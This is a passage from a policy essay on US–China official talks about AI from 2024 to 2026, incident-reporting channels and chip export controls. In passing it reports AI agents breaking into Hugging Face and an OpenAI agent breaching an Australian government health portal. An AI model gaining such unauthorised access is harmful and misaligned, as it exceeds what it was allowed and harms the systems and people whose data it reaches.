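Sceptics say that these measures manage crises without affecting the race, and the naval record supports them. FAS notes that the 1972 agreement did not directly affect the size or weaponry of either navy. The Chinese historian Zhang, in *Beyond Competition*, concludes from American records that it changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. The agreement may have helped the Soviet navy compete for funding, since no other Soviet service had such a relationship with its American counterpart. Pedrozo opposed a Chinese version partly because he thought the prestige of an agreement could win China's navy a larger share of the defence budget.

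Defenders can reply that the agreement became a model for later ones, including a 1989 accord on dangerous military activities that also covered land and air forces, but those were more measures of the same kind. The treaty limiting missile defences came out of the same summit as the naval agreement, so a record of success under the naval agreement can't have helped bring it about.

A crisis channel therefore mainly reduces the risk of war and does little about the haste that makes misalignment worse. The top of Clare's range for existential catastrophe directly due to war is 2 percent. If a quarter of that risk comes from misread incidents involving AI, and a good channel would prevent one in twenty of those catastrophes, the channel lowers the risk by 0.025 percentage points. That is a bit less than half the reduction from the alignment project in the earlier example, which cut a 6 percent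 risk by one-hundredth. With Clare's low figure, 0.05 percent, the channel's reduction is about one-hundredth of the alignment project's. Anyone who also counts wars that kill millions without threatening humanity's future should value the channel more highly.

Such a channel is cheap, though. The naval agreement needed a few officers, a code book and a meeting each year. Governments have to run the channel themselves, so outsiders are limited to drafting definitions and organising exercises, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue already does. Congress could supply one missing piece without Beijing's cooperation by requiring American developers to tell the government within a day of discovering that one of their models has attacked someone else's computers. American officials would then have information to share if their Chinese counterparts called, and misalignment researchers could learn from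 the reports even if no call came.

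## The official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

A call between Washington and Beijing about AI needs an official in each capital whose job is to take it. Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments agreed in writing on human control of nuclear weapons, a dialogue about AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. An American cabinet secretary says the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these steps requires companies in either country to change how they build AI.

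### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the meeting six months earlier, at a summit near San Francisco. The Americans sent technology specialists, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese team. This fits Hass's complaint that the two sides came with different expectations. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. In separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

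The presidents got further in Lima that November, when they made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons and said both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their own written accounts, so neither can easily deny agreeing to it.

But the promise covers very little. It doesn't restrict AI systems that warn of incoming missiles or recommend a response, so a president with ten minutes to respond could rely on both and still be the one making the decision. Neither country is publicly known to have planned to let a machine launch its missiles, so they probably gave up nothing they wanted. The statement matters mostly as a precedent. A later leader who wanted to automate the decision would have to break a public promise, and China has shown that it will sometimes accept a written limit on military AI.

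### Two versions of the September agreement

After Geneva, US and Chinese officials did not hold another formal session on AI for 28 months. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to create a Board of Trade to handle tariffs and farm goods, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). In September, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI during their eighth round of talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Commerce Ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade-consultation mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

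Trump and Xi then met in Washington. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
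| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that someone must have negotiated the wording. The most visible difference is the term for the technology. Trump dislikes "AI", and his administration now says "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing's text kept "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing. But a lawyer who took the American term literally could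 argue that no "SI incident" has ever happened, not even when agents broke into Hugging Face, because no system yet exceeds humans at nearly everything.

Under the Chinese wording, "in," the two sides had to meet in November to keep the promise, but under the American wording, "by," an earlier exchange would also have counted.

Neither passage commits either government to more than talks. They promised to exchange views, which they could do with prepared statements alone, and to set up a channel, but gave no date for it. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. If an AI-controlled drone fired on a ship by mistake, officials could plausibly use either the AI channel or the military one, and neither government has said publicly which it would use.

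### Who would report what to whom

Bessent says either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its AI models. That wording permits warnings but doesn't require them, so a government could stay silent without violating it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly defined an incident or required companies to report incidents to it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also don't say who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

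Specialists who spoke to Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, before the November meeting had different ideas about what should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour in research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thought anything involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

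Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. If an American agent did the same in China, reading some records but doing no damage, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many reports that officials stop reading them. With a high threshold, they would learn of a new kind of failure only after it had hurt people. Sisson's category of unexpected behaviour in research would catch failures earliest, but each government has the most reason to hide that behaviour.

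Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and some technical staff would need to work on it, perhaps in existing safety institutes. The governments have so far announced the last step, a line between the capitals, without the domestic reporting that would give officials information to share. OpenAI's nine-day delay in recognising its own agents shows the risk of leaving out that reporting.

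Officials may have settled more than they have published. They have good reasons to keep names and telephone numbers private. A secret definition of "incident" would be much less useful, though, because the engineers who discover an incident have to know that it is one.

### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the business channel CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI. He also said that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that none should be launched without human involvement. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

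These formulas differ in which weapons they would allow. If a general signed one order and 200 armed drones then chose their own targets for a week, the drones would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human would have been involved in launching the operation. They would fail his first, because each choice of target is a military decision. The American government has not said whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

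"Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi chose in 2024. An officer who has to approve 120 targets an hour is involved in every decision, but has only 30 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to want any human check to be quick.

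VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That wording could cover AI in weapons, but the Chinese account does not mention military use. China's own summary in 2024 did mention nuclear weapons.

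Other American remarks add little. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation. The White House did not reply to the newspaper's questions about the agreement. Eight days after Bessent's interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

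Bessent was on the trip and leads American relations with China, so he was well placed to know what the presidents said. Most likely, Trump and Xi expressed a similar attitude in conversation and Bessent described it as an agreement. The September disagreement over the term "super intelligence" is another reason for caution, because there too the Americans announced a consensus that did not appear in the Chinese text.

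The United States could fairly easily turn the attitude towards human control into a firmer commitment on its own. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the American military adopts AI, but Congress had not passed either by November. Meanwhile, in September the defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A law on human control would bind American forces whatever Beijing did, and it would give American negotiators a definition to offer.

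### The session due in November

In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 21 November, UDN reported that the governments had confirmed their next AI session for 27 November. Their teams had already held several rounds of preparation on the agenda, participants and topics.

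There seems to be no public report from the following days that the session took place or was cancelled, and as of 2 December it had no known result. China's Commerce Ministry had reported other talks quickly. It announced the farm trade talks held in Beijing on 23 and 24 November on the 25th, and in September it took only a few days to mention the first AI dialogue.

How much the silence matters depends on how often such meetings go unreported. Suppose an observer had given the session an 80 percent chance of happening, and expected to hear nothing by 2 December with a probability of 40 percent if it happened and 90 percent if it didn't. The silence would then lower the chance that it took place to 64 percent. On those guesses it probably went ahead, but the chance that it didn't has risen from 20 to 36 percent. The meeting may also have been postponed to December, or officials may have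 met by video and seen no reason to announce it.

Relations were tense in these weeks. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. On 1 December Beijing attacked that policy as an attempt to suppress its AI development and complained about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups (quoted in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). A German market report, *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), relays news that China plans export controls on certain robots from 29 December and that limits on selected AI products may follow.

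Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 on 14 and 15 December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The German report lists AI regulation among their topics, along with trade and Taiwan. Their trade truce expires less than four weeks later, on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). With that deadline so close, the leaders will probably focus mostly on tariffs and rare earths.

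### Why the governments moved

There are two plausible explanations for the September agreement. One is that it grew out of the trade talks. Trump and Xi wanted stable relations, and their negotiators were meeting regularly and could easily add AI to the agenda. The other is that the Hugging Face break-in frightened people. ChinaTechNews connects the announcement to weeks of growing calls for stricter AI rules from well-known people in technology and politics.

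The timing doesn't show whether fear or trade led to the AI dialogue. The July break-in came after the May summit, which ignored or postponed the dialogue, and before the September summit, which created it. That seems to favour fear. But the Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed on in May, also began work only in late September, and an AI dialogue conceived in May for reasons of trade could have taken just as long. Unofficial dialogues may also have helped by giving officials ideas they could pick up quickly, but they had been running since 2019, so they don't explain why the governments acted in September.

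The trade explanation does fit the form of the talks. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier, He Lifeng, run them, and the Commerce Ministry said follow-up would continue under the trade mechanism. The advantage is that He outranks any ministry official, whereas Winkler thought accords between defence ministries carried too little weight in the Chinese system. The disadvantage is that the AI dialogue depends on the tariff talks. The 1972 naval reviews survived the invasion of Afghanistan partly because naval officers ran them and had their own reasons to continue. If the trade truce collapses in January, participants in the AI dialogue have no similarly separate channel for meeting.

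The US Treasury works on both the talks and the competition with China. It directed and wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. Bessent sees no contradiction between the two roles. He told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" matters, that the United States must stay ahead, and that American frontier laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He sees the talks as a way to limit accidents during the race and does not claim that they will slow anyone down.

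### What an outsider could have added

A donor could hardly have caused the September agreement. It depended on two presidents who wanted to meet and two senior officials who were already negotiating, and a grant could not have provided either. This suggests that official talks are less tractable for anyone outside government. Years of work by others may produce nothing unless leaders want a dialogue, in which case they can create one within weeks.

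Outsiders have a better chance of influencing the details the leaders left blank. Somebody has to define a reportable incident, test the definition against cases like the Australian one, and design a form that reveals as little as possible about a model's abilities. Officials preparing the November session spent weeks discussing its agenda and might have welcomed a good two-page draft. Such drafts are most useful if they exist before an emergency, because officials who suddenly need a text use one that is ready.

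The invented figures from the naval case allow a rough comparison with direct work. At the top of Clare's range for war, a good channel lowered existential risk by 0.025 percentage points. Suppose a drafting project raised the chance of getting such a channel by 10 percentage points, which is generous. The project would then lower existential risk by an expected 0.0025 points, one twenty-fourth of the 0.06 points from the alignment project. If the drafting project cost $130,000, the average size of Founders Pledge's grants for US–China dialogues on advanced AI, the two projects would be equally cost-effective if the alignment project cost about $3.1 million. At the bottom of Clare's range, that figure would be about $125 million.

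That uncertainty is too large to let us rank the two kinds of work. It suggests that a donor who thinks war is a small part of existential risk should not fund work on official talks, while one who thinks it is a large part could reasonably pay for drafting. Because the field is so small, the case for funding applies to the first few good projects, and a tenth team writing definitions of an incident would add very little.

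### Whether the talks have changed how AI is developed

There is no public evidence that any measure agreed between the two governments has changed a training run, a safety test or a release date. The nuclear statement concerns how a state uses its weapons, the dialogue consists of discussion, and the incident channel would operate after something has gone wrong. In the formula for comparing causes, the talks have so far reduced the part of AI risk due to rivalry by roughly zero.

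The exchange on testing that Bessent described comes closest to affecting development. If American and Chinese testers compared methods and one side found a dangerous behaviour the other had missed, a company might delay a model. That would mainly reduce misalignment and misuse. None of the agreements addresses power concentration, and neither president has an obvious interest in raising it.

In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Frudd reports that after Shenzhen he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He would probably reject a rule that delayed every powerful model by six months on those grounds.

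### How much further the talks could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States leads in AI, he argued, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up (quoted by VOA). In such a race, the leader doesn't want to give up its advantage and the follower doesn't want to lock in its disadvantage, but both can accept a telephone line because it doesn't change their positions. McGuire still sees some use in dialogue, because it could help each government understand the risks and build confidence between them.

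The events of November mostly support him. Washington tightened chip restrictions while preparing for the talks, Bessent blamed Chinese models for cyberattacks a day after the presidents met, and there is no public record of the planned session taking place. If the gap between the two countries explains the limit, however, the limit could change as the gap does. A much larger American lead might make Washington relaxed and Beijing uninterested in a deal that preserved that lead. A tie could make both sides more careful or more desperate, and Armstrong and colleagues' model gives little reason to expect more care.

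People who want to build on the talks generally propose steps that each government could take at home. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Triolo believes an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rise if it protects sensitive information.

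A more ambitious proposal comes from Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system. This overlaps with Bessent's interest in testing and with the scientists' call in Venice for safety guarantees to domestic regulators. Each government could enforce such duties on its own companies, so the two sides could compare rules without inspecting each other's laboratories. It would also be the first subject in these talks that bears directly on how companies build AI. However, any duty strict enough to matter would slow some products, and each government would suspect the other of enforcing its version loosely.

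China at least says it wants to continue. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that position four days after the Washington announcement, and Xi repeated the call for coordination in Shenzhen despite the new chip rule three days earlier. Redden and Saunders would have expected Beijing to make contact conditional on better behaviour, as it did after the balloon incident. One meeting is weak evidence that Beijing's approach has changed, and Xi also had tariffs to discuss. McGuire is probably right that these two leaders won't agree to slow the race. But it is too early to rule out agreement on a written definition of an incident, which wouldn't require either country to give up any lead it has. The AI incident channel was only two months old when the presidents met in Shenzhen, and the 1972 naval agreement came four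 years after the first American proposal for talks.

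## Chip export controls and the risk that easing tension backfires

Washington and Beijing could agree on an incident channel without either giving up computing power. Chips are harder, because selling more of them to China might please Beijing but would also help Chinese companies build stronger AI. American chip controls are therefore the clearest case in which easing tension may conflict with reducing AI risk.

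### How the controls limit computing power

Developers train a large model on thousands of specialised chips at once, so a company with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer. Governments can control chips more easily than ideas because chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, issued its main controls on advanced chips in October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau tightened them a year later.

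A rough calculation can convert a gap in computing power into a lead in time. Suppose that effective computing, meaning the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently software uses them, grows fourfold a year in both countries. China would then be a year behind the United States if it had a quarter as much, and six months behind if it had half as much. The fourfold rate is invented, and a trailing company can also catch up by stealing or imitating a leader's model, but any large sale of chips to China probably shortens the American lead somewhat.

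The early controls left a gap, because Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies.

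### From the H200 sales to the November rule

In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips though not its best. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes BIS head Jeffrey Kessler saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials used to refuse such sales by default, but under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) they judge each application separately. An American laboratory has to test samples of the chips, and China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers have received.

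By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But in July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

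Much of the delay came from Beijing, which restricted imports of the H200 to make Chinese companies use domestic chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped H200 shipments to China but gave no reason.

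A day earlier, BIS had restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. BIS had therefore approved sales to Chinese companies of nearly 1,200 times as many H200-class chips as the new rule allows without a licence.

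The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. That deadline falls in mid-February 2027, about five weeks after the trade truce expires.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later, on 24 November 2026, China made a conciliatory move by extending its suspension of an export ban to 27 January, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported. The ban, imposed in December 2024, covered exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers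 use in chips and weapons. Observers widely saw it as retaliation for an earlier round of chip controls, and China first suspended it in 2025. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further (quoted in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*).

### What looser and tighter controls might do

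Looser controls might improve relations and make each government more willing to hold back. They would also give Chinese developers more computing power and narrow the American lead, which could make American companies hurry. Tighter controls would limit Chinese computing power and widen the lead, which might give American developers time for safety work, but they could also make Beijing more hostile and more determined to make its own chips.

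Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, gives a simple way to weigh the first two effects. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25. If looser controls cut the lead by a quarter, to 0.15, and enmity by an eighth, to 0.7, safety falls to about 0.21. If they cut the lead by the same amount but halved enmity, safety would rise to 0.375. Selling chips therefore helps only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

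In this model, only the leader's margin over the second-placed team matters. If OpenAI is first and Anthropic second, a wider gap between both of them and China doesn't ease the pressure on OpenAI, because it still fears losing to Anthropic. For a national lead to improve safety, the US government would have to make all the leading American companies slow down together, and no US law does this.

Full enforcement of the November rule could lengthen the lead noticeably. Before the rule, according to Hindustan Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 percent. Losing all of that would leave China with about 60 percent of the computing it would otherwise have. At the invented fourfold growth rate, it would fall about four months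 further behind, which is several times as long as OpenAI's pauses in 2026. The real effect would be smaller because BIS will grant some licences and Chinese chips will replace some of the loss.

The main long-term objection to controls is that they could push China to build up its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that a ban would have this effect, while sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that selling chips to China would itself boost the country's chip industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions. Nvidia profits from chip sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so neither man is neutral.

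Beijing's conduct in 2026 is evidence against Huang's argument. When China could legally buy American chips, Beijing restricted them to protect domestic ones, so it seems to want self-sufficiency whatever Washington does. But controls could still speed up the effort by guaranteeing customers for Chinese chipmakers. Suppose this eventually gave China 50 percent more computing power than it would otherwise have had. At fourfold annual growth, China would gain about three and a half months, nearly as much as the November rule could set it back. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years should therefore care most about the current lead, while someone who expects it in fifteen years should worry more about the chip industry that controls help to create.

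### What evidence would favour each side

The case for tighter controls would be much stronger if American companies used a growing lead to pause for longer. Anthropic's current policy makes a pause depend partly on its lead, so this is at least possible. The case would also be stronger if Chinese chip production grew no faster after November 2026 than before. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has told the Senate that controls on chipmaking machines are crucial, and if they work, China can't simply replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

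The best evidence for easing chip controls would be a concession on AI that Beijing made in return for chips, such as requiring Chinese developers to test models before release. A fall in orders for Chinese chips after American sales resumed would support Huang's argument about dependence.

Neither allowing chip sales nor restricting them has yet affected relations as critics or supporters of each policy would predict. The governments agreed to an AI dialogue nine months after Trump allowed H200 sales, but they were also negotiating over tariffs, and few of the chips had reached mainland China. Three days after the November rule came out, Xi received Trump warmly and promised more cooperation on AI. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that the controls gave Xi a reason to be friendly, since he needed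 Trump to prevent further ones.

This restraint may not last. The Democrats, who want stricter controls, take charge of Congress in January, and Chinese officials have kept the option to retaliate. If Beijing cancelled November's AI session because of the chip rule, the rule damaged the main official channel on AI within two weeks.

### Three views of the lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued for keeping a lead and using part of it for safety. He expected AI to start automating AI research. After that, a few months could separate a system that researchers roughly understand from one far beyond them, so even a short lead could matter a great deal. He therefore wanted much better security at American laboratories as well as more computing power, since a lead is of little use if a spy can copy the model.

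As Rendall and colleagues objected, this argument depends on Washington choosing to use its lead for safety. Officials who have just won an advantage over China may want to use it for weapons instead. The argument would be more convincing if Washington made a public commitment, such as a law requiring all American developers to pause under stated conditions, provided the nearest Chinese model was at least a year behind.

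Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that a state could safely pull far ahead in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They argue that if a state seemed close to dominating the world through AI, a rival would sabotage its AI projects. The rival could start with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and want states to make it more stable by giving clear warnings and building data centres away from cities.

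Suppose a trailing state rates the harm of permanent subordination at 100 and the harm it would risk by sabotaging its rival, including war, at 30. If sabotage always worked, the state would attack once it saw more than a 30 percent chance that its rival would otherwise subordinate it. If sabotage worked only half the time, it would wait until that chance passed 60 percent. Deterrence is therefore weakest when sabotage is unreliable, which gives both sides a reason to hide or disperse their data centres. Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other is, and a state that misjudges this could start a war over an ordinary product.

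Chip controls have mixed effects on this kind of deterrence. A control that widens the American lead makes sabotage look more worthwhile to China. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to track advanced chips closely, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. Such tracking would serve both powers, and the customer checks in the November rule could help with it even if Washington later allowed more sales.

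Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, shares Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that Chinese policy has focused more on using AI throughout the economy. In his view, American talk of a race weakens regulation at home, makes cooperation look naive, and justifies controls that Chinese leaders can take as proof that Washington wants to hold China back. If they respond with a crash programme of their own, that talk will have caused a real race. He and Stephen Cave warned of this danger in 2018.

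The H200 applications don't disprove his argument, because companies that want millions of chips may need them for shopping, video and chatbots. But American officials can't see China's secret programmes, and they would bear the consequences of being wrong. If they think there is a 20 percent chance that China is racing, some controls may be worthwhile as insurance. They could still stop describing every Chinese advance as an enemy victory without giving up any computing power. More careful language is less likely to backfire than any other way of easing rivalry over chips.

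### Know-how, cheating and outside checks

The worry that unofficial meetings leak know-how applies even more to the official exchange on testing that Bessent described. To find out whether a model can attack a power grid, testers have to learn how to draw out that ability, and a military could use the same techniques. The side that knows less usually gains more from such an exchange.

American officials faced a similar choice over Pakistan's nuclear weapons after 2001. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure them, including on training, fences and detection equipment. Because of legal restrictions, the United States withheld the electronic locks that stop anyone without the right codes from detonating a warhead. Pakistani officials also feared that American locks would contain a hidden off switch. AI testers could similarly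 share what a test found and how to secure a model, while withholding the prompts and training methods that produced the dangerous behaviour.

Cheating is a more serious danger for any agreement that limits what the two sides build. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a much larger weapons programme. It and its military partners eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

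In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for 14 years. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

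The treaty did less damage to American security than this history might suggest, because President Nixon had already unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that stopped training advanced AI would be much more exposed, because it would be giving up the technology its rival was secretly building. A cheater that started one year behind and kept progressing at the same rate would catch up after one year of the other side's pause. An AI agreement modeled on the 1972 treaty would therefore be dangerous even if inspectors could eventually catch every violation.

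A settlement between Washington and Beijing could also remove an outside check on each. Rivals expose one another's abuses, shelter dissidents and offer other countries an alternative supplier. If the two agreed that only they could build the most advanced AI, a small group in either capital might find it easier to gain unchecked power, since no third country would have comparable systems. After 1815 the European great powers kept the peace among themselves for decades, but the conservative ones also helped each other put down revolts. Austrian troops crushed a constitutional government in Naples in 1821, and French troops did the same in Spain in 1823.

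But rivalry protects poorly against tyranny. Leaders who face a foreign enemy find it easier to demand secrecy and emergency powers, and neither the United States nor China could do much to stop a coup in the other. Easing tension probably reduces the risk of most forms of power concentration but raises the risk of a joint US-Chinese monopoly. Negotiators could lower that risk by giving other countries and independent auditors a role from the start.

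### Which measures can governments try and then withdraw?

A government that is unsure whether a measure will help should prefer one it can undo.

| Measure | Main way it could backfire | How far a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A false report misleads the other side | Almost completely |
| Unofficial dialogue | Participants reveal training methods | It can end the meetings but can't recover the know-how |
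| Exchange of testing methods | Testers learn to draw out dangerous abilities | It can end the exchange but can't recover the methods |
| Licences for rented computing | Chinese developers train stronger models | It can cut off access, but the models remain |
| Chip sales to China | Chinese developers train stronger models for years | It can stop new sales, but delivered chips remain |
| Agreement to slow development | One side cheats | It can resume work, but may have lost its lead |
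| Joint US–China AI monopoly | No rival can check the owners | Very little once the two sides have merged staff and systems |

American officials can order a data centre in Malaysia to stop renting chips to a Chinese company, but they can't get an H200 back from Beijing once it has been sold. Yet in 2026 Washington opened the way for sales before restricting rentals. If it wants to offer China a concession on chips, a three-month licence for rented computing would be better. The licence would be renewable only if Beijing kept up the AI talks and reported serious incidents. The November rule leaves room for this because BIS will judge applications case by case. Chinese officials might reject such a short licence, with some reason, as a way to control them, but a refusal would also show how much they valued access.

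The offer would be reversible only if the licences could be enforced. If a data centre's owner can evade a licence through a shell company, granting it is close to selling the chips outright. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had acknowledged in testimony that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

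### Direct work can backfire too

Direct work on AI risks can also backfire, because alignment research can hasten the systems it is meant to control. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI from human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make advanced systems safer. OpenAI later used the technique to build ChatGPT, whose success in 2022 set off a commercial rush. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, has argued that the research still did more good than harm, and competitors might have found the method soon anyway.

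Work on the other two risks can conflict. A company that limits a dangerous model to a few trusted customers reduces misuse but gives those customers an advantage over everyone else. The open-weight models that campaigners call for in response would spread power more widely but make misuse easier. Publication is also harder to reverse than most diplomacy, because nobody can recall a research paper or a downloaded model.

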